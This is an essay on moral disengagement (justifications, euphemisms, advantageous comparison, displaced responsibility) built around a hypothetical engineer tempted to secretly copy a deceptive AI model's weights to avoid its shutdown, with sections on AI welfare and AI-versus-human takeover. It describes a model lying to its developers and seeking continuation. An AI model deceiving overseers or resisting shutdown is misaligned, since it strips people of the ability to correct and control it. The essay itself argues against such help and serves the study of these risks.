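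A better reply comes from *Moral disengagement revisited* (Bandura, 2017), a letter about drone warfare that he had written a year earlier. It separates a military mission from the means of carrying it out. Soldiers who believe the war is just can be morally engaged in the mission and still need to disengage from the killing it involves. On this view, York could have weighed his principles honestly when he decided to fight and then relied on disengagement in the trenches. Some soldiers don't manage to disengage, and Bandura mentions "moral injury", a condition in which guilt and self-loathing haunt people who have violated their deepest convictions.

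Surveys from Russia fit this division fairly well. Gulevich, Osin and Chernov (2024), in *Dark Triad and the attitude toward military violence against civilians*, questioned three samples of 736, 795 and 752 residents between May and November 2022. The "dark triad" is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. These traits had almost no relationship with people's attitudes to the cause itself, military action abroad, but people who scored higher on them were consistently more likely to support violence against civilians.

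The letter also illustrates Dahl and Waltzer's complaint. A drone operator had said he found it less disturbing to kill jihadists who murdered gay men and raped Yazidi women. Bandura classed this as treating the enemy as subhuman. But the operator may simply have believed, as many people do, that killing murderers and rapists is less wrong than killing other people.

Dahl and Waltzer's criticism is very damaging to the questionnaires and the 2006 survey, because agreeing with a general justification is poor evidence that someone has switched off a principle. It does less damage to the idea that people sometimes switch off their principles. For the engineer, the distinction between mission and means is probably the most useful part of the debate. She could care sincerely about the model's welfare and still rely on excuses when she lies to her colleague or avoids thinking about who might get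 hurt.

### How to tell a judgement from an excuse

If both happen, it would help to be able to tell them apart. Researchers still need to test the signs proposed below, and no single sign is decisive.

One sign is consistency. If the engineer believes that a being's possible suffering justifies deceiving her colleagues and putting strangers at risk, she should accept the same argument from other people. She could ask what she would think of a laboratory worker who secretly released infected animals out of pity, and whether she would do as much for a rude and unhelpful model as for the one she has enjoyed talking to. If she applies the principle only where she already wants to act, it is more likely to be an excuse. This sign works better for detecting excuses than for detecting good judgement, because fanatics can be very consistent. It isn't conclusive even for excuses, because many sincere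 people are inconsistent.

Another sign is openness to evidence. Someone who has honestly weighed the matter can usually say what would change their mind, and will want to find out whether it's true. The engineer might decide to refuse if the model made up its account of its distress, and then ask a colleague to check. If she avoids the check, or gives a new reason each time someone rebuts the last one, the reason she gives is probably not her real motive.

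It also matters whether a person's reason came before their wish to act. Bandura observes in the 1999 paper that people supposedly choose what to do based on how serious they judge a threat to be, but that a preference for violence often distorts this judgement. The engineer has more cause to be suspicious of herself if she first became interested in the moral status of AI an hour after the model asked for help than if she wrote about it years before the model contacted her. This is only a rough guide, since people often think about a moral question for the first time when they face it. York gave serious thought to just war only after the army had called him up, and that doesn't make his conclusion insincere.

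Dahl and Waltzer's interviews with college students about cheating show how difficult this can be. All the students remembered cheating, and nearly all said it is generally wrong. About half said they had not thought they were doing anything wrong at the time. Others said they had wanted to help a fellow student or had run out of time. Dahl and Waltzer take these answers as signs of uncertainty and competing concerns, though Bandura could take them as excuses. Dahl and Waltzer acknowledge that such memories need corroboration.

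### Rescuing a model that may suffer

There are serious arguments for concern about the welfare of AI systems. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues, including the philosopher David Chalmers, argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant interests in the near future. They did not claim that any existing system was conscious, but they recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their models and prepare policies.

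Many experts and members of the public also take the possibility seriously. In 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 Americans how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

| By the year | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
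| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

An engineer who thinks that the model might suffer is therefore not making up an eccentric theory to suit herself.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Users defended the model even though it had known faults, including excessive flattery after an update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The campaigners acted in public and asked the company to change its mind, which is very different from secretly helping a model escape its developers' control. The episode shows that people can become attached enough to a model to defend it, but it is little evidence of how many would break their own moral rules to do so.

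The belief that a model may suffer does not by itself justify helping one that is known to be misaligned. The engineer would first need some reason to think that this model has interests that shutting it down would harm. The model's own statements would be weak evidence, because it has deceived people before and has something to gain.

The engineer would also need to explain why the model's interests entitle it to keep running. A patient with a dangerous infection has full moral status, and doctors may still isolate them. If the model matters morally, the company may owe it decent treatment, but it doesn't follow that anyone should set it loose. The comparison fails if the company plans to delete the model, since deletion is more like killing a patient than isolating one. But the company could instead store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without running it.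 Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The engineer could ask her employer to do the same, which would protect much of what she cares about and put hardly anyone at risk.

Finally, she would have to weigh the model's interests against everyone else's. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that shutting it down would be as bad as killing a person, and that keeping it running adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. The expected harm of a shutdown is equivalent to 0.1 deaths (0.1 × 1), and the expected harm of helping is one death (0.001 × 1,000), so she should refuse. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm of helping would be 0.01 deaths, and the calculation would favor helping. These figures are invented, and hers would be little more reliable. Bandura calls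 such calculations "slippery" because the future is uncertain and people's predictions are biased. Bias is a particular risk here because she wants to help the model and is choosing the figures herself.

### Helping in order to prevent something worse

Even if the engineer doesn't believe the model can suffer, she might believe that helping it would prevent a greater harm. The model could tell her that a rival company is about to release something far more dangerous, or that it is close to a medical discovery that will be lost if it is shut down.

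Bandura describes two judgements that make violence acceptable on such grounds, and both apply to her. People first decide that peaceful methods won't work, and then that their own harmful act will prevent more suffering than it causes. They may also treat a small threat as a large one because they expect it to grow. Comparisons with the past can also influence the decision. Bandura cites a 1981 experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich in which people considered how the United States should respond when a totalitarian country threatened a small nation. They favoured intervention more when the crisis resembled Munich, where the democracies gave in to Hitler, than when it resembled Vietnam. An engineer who thinks of the model as a fugitive slave will probably decide differently from one who thinks of it as a persuasive fraudster in custody, though neither comparison gives her much evidence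 about the model.

The argument could sometimes be right. A misaligned model might know about a real danger, and a rule against ever acting on what it says could do harm. But an engineer can usually act on the warning without helping the model. She could take it to the safety team, a regulator or a journalist, who could look for evidence from another source. Edward Snowden, Dahl and Waltzer's opening example, broke the law and his written promises when he leaked information about government surveillance for what he considered a greater good. People still disagree about whether he was right, but they can examine his case because he gave his evidence to the press. If the engineer secretly kept the model running, nobody else could check her reasons.

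## Euphemistic names for harmful acts

A euphemism is easier to use than a justification because it gives a harmful act a mild name without making an obvious argument that other people could dispute. A colleague can challenge the engineer's claim that she has a duty to rescue the model, but if she says she is "looking after continuity", the colleague may not realise there is anything to discuss. After a while, the engineer may stop realising it too.

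### How a mild name changes a judgement

People tend to sort an act into a category before they judge it. *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* (Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2021) draws on Kreps and Monin's proposal that people carry mental templates of what a moral violation looks like. The word "bribe" matches one of these templates, but "facilitating payment" sounds like a fee for a service, so a listener may treat it as a business matter without consulting their own views on corruption. Similarly, an engineer who thinks of copying the model as a "backup" will judge it by the rules for backups.

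Mild names also hide who acted and who was harmed. "Kill" implies a killer and a victim, but "wildlife control", which Farrow and colleagues list as a euphemism for killing animals, leaves out the killer and presents the animals only as something to be managed. Bandura made a similar point about passive sentences that omit whoever acted. "The weights were moved", for example, leaves out the engineer who moved them and the people who might have objected.

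A speaker can mislead people with a euphemism without saying anything false. "Biosolids", for example, is an accepted name for treated sewage sludge. If a farmer's neighbours hear it and imagine compost, the farmer can deny having misled them, because they drew that conclusion themselves.

### Experiments on judging other people

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, examined these effects in 1,906 residents of the United States across four studies. Participants read statements about someone's actions that used either a mild term or a harsh one, such as Emily working at a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*). They judged the actions more favourably when the term was mild.

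In the first two studies, participants also rated how true and how deceptive the statements were, and considered both kinds largely truthful and distinct from lies. In the third, participants rated speakers who used such terms as much more moral and trustworthy than liars. However, the speakers were strangers with unknown motives, which Walker acknowledged as a limitation. People might be less generous towards someone with an obvious interest in the matter.

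Euphemisms can do damage in reports to managers because they don't sound like lies. Farrow and colleagues cite Lucas and Fyke's case study of the sexual abuse scandal at Pennsylvania State University, and explain that supervisors can misread vague reports of wrongdoing and so escape responsibility. If the engineer tells her manager that the model "expressed a preference about its deployment", she has in a sense reported the request, but the manager could easily do nothing about it.

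Farrow and colleagues ran their own experiment with 680 people in France. Half read about six questionable business practices and half about six good ones, in either plain or mild wording, so that 170 people saw each version. They rated each practice from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. These are the results for the questionable practices:

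| Plain wording | Mild wording | Average rating, plain and mild | Would sign a petition against it, plain and mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassed staff so that they would resign without compensation | Increased "professional constraints", after which staff left voluntarily | 1.11 and 3.00 | 81% and 28% |
| Fired several employees | Invited them to continue their careers in more promising sectors | 3.52 and 4.71 | 11% and 6% |
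| Spread sewage sludge on farmland | Spread biosolids on farmland | 2.35 and 3.18 | 48% and 35% |
| Used a supplier that employs young children | Used a supplier that hires "young employees" under the legal working age | 1.18 and 1.76 | 80% and 65% |
| Paid officials a €200,000 bribe to win a contract | Paid them a €200,000 "soft commission" to win it | 1.56 and 2.00 | 53% and 50% |
| Polluted a river | Discharged effluents into a river | 1.18 and 1.08 | 84% and 84% |

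The result for harassment is striking, but the two versions gave readers different information. Only readers of the plain version learned that the company wanted people to resign so that it could avoid paying them. In the bribery example, readers of both versions learned who received the money, how much and what it was for. The mild name raised the rating by less than half a point and made no reliable difference to the petition. Six examples aren't enough to be sure, but much of a euphemism's effect seems to come from the facts it leaves out.

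Euphemisms for the questionable practices also worked about as well on participants who thought companies were hypocritical as on the others. Farrow and colleagues had expected them to fail with the first group.

### Do people fool themselves as well?

All these participants were judging somebody else, but Bandura's theory is about how people judge themselves. To support it, he cites a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Edward Diener and colleagues let adults be physically aggressive towards another person. The researchers gave the activity a harmless sporting label for some participants and called it aggression for others. Those who heard the sporting label were much more aggressive.

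The experiment is valuable because it measured what people did, but it is better evidence that labels affect behaviour than of why they do. It doesn't prove that the label suppressed anyone's conscience. Players in a rough game have usually agreed to take some knocks, so participants may have reasonably inferred that the other person didn't mind. Diener and his colleagues were also studying deindividuation, a loss of self-awareness that was supposed to release people from their usual restraint. Diener (1977) concluded in *Deindividuation* that research had failed to confirm that deindividuation causes antisocial behaviour.

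Farrow and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Rittenburg and colleagues in which people were more likely to say they would take a business action when it was described euphemistically. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), a review of research on language and economic choices, reports that the labels on the available actions changed moral judgements in dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. None of these studies followed people who knowingly did something seriously harmful and renamed it for their own comfort, as the engineer would.

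### Where the effect fails

In their fourth study, Walker and colleagues found that the wording had a smaller effect on participants who were given factual details of the events, though they stress that the effect did not disappear. This suggests that the engineer, who knows exactly what the model did, would be harder to fool than a colleague who has only heard about a "continuity project". But these participants had the details in front of them, while the engineer might know the facts and rarely think about them. A mild name would make it easier to avoid thinking about them.

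A euphemism also seems to lose its force once everybody knows what it refers to. Faunalytics' *Pork Or Pig?* describes two randomised trials that compared words like "pork" and "beef" with "pig" and "cow". *Pork Or Pig Beef Or Cow*, RIAAK's summary of the trials, reports that the wording changed neither people's attitudes to animal welfare nor how much meat they said they ate. This makes sense, since people who read "pork" already know that it comes from a pig.

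Some euphemisms backfire. Gernsbacher and colleagues (2016) found in *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* that people viewed disabled individuals more negatively when they were described as having "special needs" than when their disability was named. In the French experiment, "discharged effluents" received a slightly worse rating than "polluted".

People may also notice this influence more than expected. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) asked participants to read a report about two people and varied which of them, if either, it called a victim. Participants tended to support whoever was called the victim, but the effect was reliable only among those who later identified that wording as having influenced them. These participants may have noticed the influence as they read, or looked afterwards for a reason for their support.

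### The vocabulary of giving up control to AI

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, argued that humans and machines had already begun to merge and were in a phase of "co-evolution", and that humans would be the first species "to design our own descendants". He used similar language in a 2025 post, quoted in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), where he wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

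Altman discussed the danger openly in the same post. He warned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict and that humanity could end up as just a "bootloader" for digital intelligence, and he called for worldwide coordination. But phrases are easier to repeat than whole posts, and a reader who remembers only the phrases would miss most of this.

Other people have used other terms. Torres reports that Google co-founder Larry Page has argued that things will almost certainly turn out well if we "let digital minds be free". Torres also quotes OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sterri's *AI and the Transition Paradox* discusses a "transition" to a world with little demand for human labour. "Handover" is also a natural word for giving AI systems decisions that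 people now make.

| Term | Plain equivalent | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Merge" (Altman) | People put electrodes in their brains, or become very attached to chatbots | Which of these it means, who has control afterwards, and whether anyone can refuse |
| "Design our own descendants" (Altman) | Some people build AI systems or alter human genes to produce beings more capable than us | That a few people would do the designing, and that the "descendants" could take over while we are still alive |
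| "Co-evolution" (Altman) | Companies change their AI products, and the products change how people behave | That the people who run the companies make choices and could make different ones |
| "Let digital minds be free" (Page, as Torres reports it) | Nobody restricts what AI systems do | What the systems might do to people |
| "Highly autonomous systems" (OpenAI) | AI systems that work without a person directing each step | Whether anyone checks the work or can stop it |
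| "Transition" (Sterri) | Employers no longer need most people's labour | Who loses income and status, though Sterri says this openly |
| "Handover" | People let AI systems make decisions that people now make | Who agreed to it, and whether people could take the decisions back |

"Merge" is the most slippery of these terms because it covers so much. Altman's examples range from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and Torres quotes a 2016 remark in which he imagined that people could upload their brains to the cloud. Someone who approves of medical implants may therefore seem to have approved of the rest. The word also suggests a business merger, which both parties agree to, but nobody has asked most people to agree to this one.

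Similar language sometimes serves nearly the opposite purpose. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", but presents it as one of the breakthroughs humans will need to keep their grasp on the world. A reader can't tell from the word "fusion" whether people would keep control or lose it.

### A substitution test

A simple way to check a term is to replace it with a plain description and see whether the judgement changes. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a review of research on linguistic framing, point out that its effects are not inevitable because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. The test is one way of doing this:

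1. Write down who does what, to whom, who agreed to it and whether anyone can undo it.
2. Remove anything from this description that the evidence doesn't support.
3. Put the description in place of the term and judge the act again.
4. If the judgement has changed, find the fact that changed it.

Suppose the engineer writes in her notes that she is "making a backup". Put plainly, the model has deceived its developers and she is secretly copying it to a server they don't control. If she was comfortable with the first description but is uneasy about the second, the word "backup" probably kept her from thinking about the secrecy and the loss of control.

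The same test helps to identify accurate technical language. A doctor thinks no worse of a "myocardial infarction" when someone calls it a heart attack. Similarly, an engineer who says that an AI agent "ran autonomously for six hours" means that nobody approved its individual steps during that time, and spelling this out should not change another engineer's opinion of what happened. A member of the public might be alarmed, but only because they have just learned what the term means, so the test should use people who already understand it.

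The same word can also pass the test in one sentence and fail it in another. "Autonomy" fairly describes how an agent works. But "we should respect the model's autonomy" relies on the moral weight the word has when applied to people. The plain version here might be that nobody should check what a deceptive model does. Some people would still agree, but they would then have to defend that claim.

The test works less well if the mild term comes first. In experiments with 3,081 participants, Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, found that mild labels for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less serious and made people less keen to punish them. The effect shrank but did not vanish when the researchers explicitly translated the labels into plain terms. The engineer would be safer writing the plain description before she settles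 on a name, or showing it to a colleague who has never heard the mild name.

The second step of the test matters because a harsh description can mislead as much as a mild one. Torres writes that, by Altman's own account, the best case is that "we will be enslaved and then eliminated". Altman's post does say that a merge is probably the best case, but it describes a team whose members care about one another's well-being. This may be unrealistic, but it is a different claim. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* equates his good outcome with the extinction of our species, which may fit uploaded minds but hardly fits a person with a brain implant. People who sympathise with AI use loaded terms too. In the passage Torres quotes, the alternative to freedom for digital minds is to "enslave them", which assumes that they have the moral standing of people.

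Plain language may also be unpopular. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, compared partisan phrases for looser voter identification rules and more postal voting, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", with a neutral description of the same measures. People trusted speakers who used their own side's phrases more than they trusted neutral speakers, and considered them more open-minded. If AI sympathizers and their critics react the same way, someone who insists on a plain description may lose some trust on both sides.

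## Advantageous comparison with humanity's record

In advantageous comparison, someone makes a harmful act look mild by comparing it with something worse, even if they call the act by its plain name. A theft, for example, looks smaller next to a murder. In their 1996 paper, Bandura and colleagues suggested that the more flagrant the other act is, the more trifling, or even kind, one's own will seem. The person making the comparison chooses the other act, and that choice largely determines how the harmful act looks. Copying a deceptive model to a private server looks trivial compared with a war but serious compared with taking a dangerous virus home from a laboratory.

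The engineer could tell herself that copying the model is nothing compared with what governments do. This is bad reasoning, because governments will do those things whether or not she copies it. She could also argue that if the model ends up in charge, it could hardly do worse than the people in charge now. This claim could be true, because it compares the model with the people who would otherwise be in charge.

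### How often people use it

To measure comparison, the 1996 questionnaire included the statements that stealing some money is not too serious compared with stealing a lot, and that it is okay to insult a classmate because beating them is worse. The pupils used comparison and euphemism less than they used worthy causes, denials of responsibility or contempt for the victim. Bandura and colleagues thought this was because both require "dexterous cognitive skills". If so, an adult engineer should find comparison easier than a twelve-year-old does. Another possible explanation is that the pupils saw through the statements, since nobody has to choose between insulting a classmate and beating one.

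The same paper cites experiments in which four of the mechanisms made people more aggressive: displacement of responsibility, diffusion of responsibility, dehumanization and euphemism. It cites none for advantageous comparison.

### Experiments on contrast

Context affects moral judgements. In 1968 Allen Parducci reported that people judged a misdeed more leniently when it appeared in a list of nastier ones. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked participants to act as an ethics committee and accept or reject 240 proposals for scientific studies. Participants for whom unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96 then rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start, while those who saw a constant mix did not change.

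An excuse depends on the opposite effect, in which doubtful acts start to look acceptable as serious wrongs become common. Levari and colleagues tested this direction only with coloured dots, and found that participants were less likely to call a given dot blue when blue dots became more common. An engineer who spent her evenings reading about massacres might likewise become more tolerant of doubtful acts, but this is a guess. FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists the study among those that researchers want to repeat with new data.

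The largest set of experiments mostly contradicts Bandura's view that misconduct is judged more leniently beside something worse. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. In the first, participants judged two entertainers, one accused of violent sexual assault by more than 80 women and the other accused of milder sexual misconduct by five. Participants who had just read about the first man wanted to punish the second more, at 5.49 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.92 among those who judged the second man first. The share who wanted the second man banned from the entertainment industry was also higher, at 70% compared with 64%.

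Geiser and colleagues think people avoid sounding as if they excuse a bad act. In another experiment, participants saw pairs of crimes, one clearly worse than the other. They answered "equal" 35% of the time when asked which deserved more punishment and 60% of the time when asked which deserved less, although the two questions are logically equivalent.

Listeners seem to think better of people who show this caution. In the last experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the morality of someone comparing two cases of sexual misconduct.

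| What the speaker was asked | Agreed that the cases differ | Refused to distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| Does the worse offender deserve more punishment? | 5.51 | 3.58 |
| Does the lesser offender deserve less punishment? | 4.42 | 5.16 |

This may help explain why people so often argue for AI by attacking humanity's record. "Helping the model isn't as bad as starting a war" and "human governments have done far worse" make the same comparison, but the first plays down a harm and the second condemns one. If these results carry over, the second would make the speaker look better.

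However, the participants were judging strangers and had no reason to want a lenient verdict, whereas the engineer would be judging herself. The reluctance to play things down also disappeared in a supplementary experiment when the harm was minor, such as a headache, so the engineer may not feel it if she already thinks of her favour to the model as minor.

Comparison does seem to work when it turns an accusation back on the accuser. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin, interviewed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2024), studied "whataboutism", in which a country answers criticism by pointing to similar misdeeds, usually the critic's own. They found that it made Americans less willing to support criticising or penalising the other country. It has worked in court too. At Nuremberg, Admiral Karl Dönitz avoided punishment for unrestricted submarine warfare partly because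 his lawyer showed that the United States Navy had fought the same way in the Pacific. (The tribunal still imprisoned him for other crimes.)

If a colleague objected to her plan, the engineer could try something similar by asking what right humans have to complain. But evidence that a comparison can disarm critics doesn't show that it can ease a person's own conscience, and the experimental evidence on that is limited.

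### The argument that AI could hardly do worse

The strongest version of the argument begins with the twentieth century, when governments fought two world wars and caused famines, including one in China that killed tens of millions of people. Corrupt officials still steal money meant for hospitals and schools. Much of this harm comes from motives that an AI might not have, such as greed, fear of losing office, loyalty to relatives and the desire for revenge. Ruthless people are also especially keen to gain power. Continued human rule isn't safe either, because several governments could start a nuclear war.

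The Jakarta Post (2026) describes the appeal of replacing politicians with "disinterested and incorruptible" AI that doesn't need to sleep, but also calls the idea terrifying. Tom Davidson, who writes about the risk that people or AI systems could seize power, gives a more careful defence in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a person or small group using AI.

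Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors anyone. A human who seized power would probably be more narcissistic or manipulative than most people, and might be sadistic. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid some disastrous mistakes a human ruler might make.

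Davidson hedges this heavily and calls the piece a rough research note. He accepts that an AI takeover would suggest that the AI's developers had failed to align it. He thinks AI values are harder to predict than human ones. He also worries that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which could teach it to get things done efficiently without teaching it to care about people. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average.

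Davidson's conclusion is about two kinds of takeover, so even if he is right, it is no reason to prefer AI rule to an elected government. It would help the engineer's case only if she had good evidence that someone was about to use AI to seize power, and even then she could warn people without helping the model.

### What people tell pollsters

Sympathizers could also point to public opinion. In the first of the best-known polls, run by IE University in Spain in 2019, a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to politicians for important decisions about running their country, according to Landi's *A quarter of Europeans trust AI more than politicians* (2019). The poll also prompted the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, and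 51% of the Europeans were in favour, according to Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms survey shows* (2021). Chinese respondents were even more in favour, as a philosopher at the university recalls in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026).

A later survey is less encouraging for sympathizers. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help steer technology, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues.

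| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Whether AI should make important decisions about running the country, in preference to politicians | About 25% of Europeans said yes |
| IE University, 2021 | Whether to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% agreed |
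| Global Dialogues, round 9 | How they would most like community decisions handled | 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide |
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | Whether AI should decide the rules everyone lives under, supposing it decides more accurately than humans | 65.8% said never |

The first two rows come from different questions, so they don't show that support doubled in two years. The 2021 question also combined two proposals, and some people may have said yes mainly because they wanted fewer politicians. Yet The Jakarta Post was still quoting the 51% figure in July 2026.

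The Global Dialogues results suggest that many people who think AI would decide better still don't want it to decide. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected. The respondents were not representative of their countries. They had reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35, so one might have expected them to be unusually open to AI. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar pattern in a survey in Britain and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing decisions over to it.

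None of these questions mentioned an AI that had deceived its developers. Most respondents probably imagined a system that worked as intended, so even the 51% offers little support for someone who wants to help a misaligned one.

### What the comparison leaves out

The argument compares the worst things human governments have done with an imagined, perfect AI government, but people don't face a choice between Mao's China and a perfect machine. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy, because governments that face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent one. If this is roughly right, the record of famine is an argument for better human institutions. People could also use AI to detect corruption or plan food supplies while keeping the power to overrule it, which is close to what half the Global Dialogues respondents wanted.

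The argument also depends on the AI having aims the public could accept, which a misaligned system lacks by definition. "Incorruptible" means that nobody can bribe a ruler to abandon its aims. This is a virtue in a ruler with good aims, but in one with bad aims it removes a possible way to escape its rule, and so does never needing to sleep. Even if the engineer accepts everything Davidson writes about the average AI, she knows that this model deceived its developers, which is evidence that it is worse than average.

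A bad AI ruler could also be harder to get rid of than a human one. Voters, rivals and revolutions have removed human rulers, and those who keep power eventually die. Stalin's successors released many of his prisoners, and Mao's abandoned many of his economic policies. An AI doesn't grow old, and it can copy itself to other computers.

Human rulers also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, so the public can resist by refusing. In an interview about gradual disempowerment, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses a paper arguing that AI able to do all human work would inevitably erode human power. He compares this to the way kings became figureheads while others controlled the new wealth. If the paper is right, people could lose much of their ability to resist by refusing, even under an AI that never seized power by force.

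Complaints about existing governments also carry less weight when people can vote those governments out. Romania Insider's *Romanians among EU citizens most favorable to dictatorship, poll says* describes a poll in five European countries in which 76% of Greeks and 68% of French respondents were disappointed with how democracy works, but nearly 70% of all respondents said they would reject an authoritarian regime. People can think badly of their politicians and still want to keep a system that lets them choose new ones.

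### When a small chance of permanent harm outweighs the rest

A simple calculation shows how much depends on removal. Suppose human misgovernment ruins the lives of 2% of people in every century. If one unit of harm is 1% of the people in one century, that comes to 20 units over ten centuries.

Now suppose that AI rule has a 97% chance of going well and ruining only 0.2% of lives per century, or 2 units over the whole period. It has a 3% chance of going badly and ruining everyone's life. If nobody can remove the AI in the bad case, the harm is 100 units per century, or 1,000 in total. If people regain control after one century and return to ordinary human government, the total is 100 + (9 × 2) = 118 units.

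| | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human rule | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| AI rule, if people can remove a bad AI after a century | (0.97 × 2) + (0.03 × 118) | 5.5 |
| AI rule, if nobody can ever remove it | (0.97 × 2) + (0.03 × 1,000) | 31.9 |

In the last row, AI rule is ten times better than human rule in 97 cases out of 100 but is still the worse choice. The 3% chance that it goes badly accounts for 30 of the 31.9 units, yet it is the part people are most likely to overlook, because they tend to neglect small probabilities. With these figures, permanent AI rule is better only if that chance is below about 1.8%.

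A defender of AI rule could fairly object that humans might also cause a permanent disaster, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. If human rule carries a 1% chance of a disaster as bad as the worst AI outcome, its expected harm rises to (0.99 × 20) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 29.8, still slightly below the 31.9 for AI rule. At 2%, it rises to 39.6, and AI rule has the lower expected harm. So the comparison depends mostly on which kind of rule is more likely to end in an irreversible disaster. Humanity's record is a poor guide to this because it contains only disasters that humanity survived and no examples of AI rule.

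These figures are invented, and the 3% wouldn't apply to the engineer's model anyway. It describes an AI that its developers had tried to align and that showed no sign of misalignment. Her model has already lied to the people responsible for it, so the chance that its rule would go badly must be much higher.

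## Displacing responsibility onto an authority or an agent

Justifications, euphemisms and comparisons make a harmful act look better, whereas displacing responsibility lets someone admit that an act is bad but treat it as someone else's doing. People do this by following orders or by getting somebody else to carry out what they want. The engineer could copy the model because it told her to, or she could tell an AI coding agent to "make sure nothing is lost in the shutdown" and leave it to work out what that involves.

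### Milgram's experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were taking part in a study of learning. Each volunteer, as the "teacher", read out pairs of words and was told to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter pressed them to continue. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, his final prompt was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

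Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked his original records and compared 21 of the versions in *Meta-Milgram*. In the table below, the learner is in another room and cries out, and the experimenter stays with the teacher, except where noted.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
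| Learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, with a phone number for questions | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| A fellow "teacher" takes charge after the experimenter leaves | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 4 of 20 | 20% |
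| Teacher decides how strong the shocks are | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Fewer people obeyed when the learner was close to them or the experimenter was far away. The samples were small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. When the experimenter left, obedience fell by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 60. The difference in obedience between leaving a recording and leaving only a phone number could easily be due to chance.

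The last row shows that hardly anyone wanted to give severe shocks. Of the 14 features that Haslam and colleagues compared, whether the experimenter explicitly directed the teacher to increase the voltage had the strongest effect. The experimenter's official status seems to have mattered less than textbooks suggest, since 11 of 20 teachers obeyed an apparent fellow volunteer. An AI model has no rank in the engineer's company, but the engineer might still obey it if somebody with rank had put it in charge.

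The experiments also had serious faults. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going, and Milgram's notes suggest that participants found some versions hard to take seriously. Teachers who couldn't see the learner may have found it easier to doubt that he was in pain, so disbelief may explain part of the effect of distance.

### Feeling less responsible under orders

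Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. This is hard to test by asking them because, as *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* points out, people who have harmed someone may try to avoid blame by saying they felt less in control.

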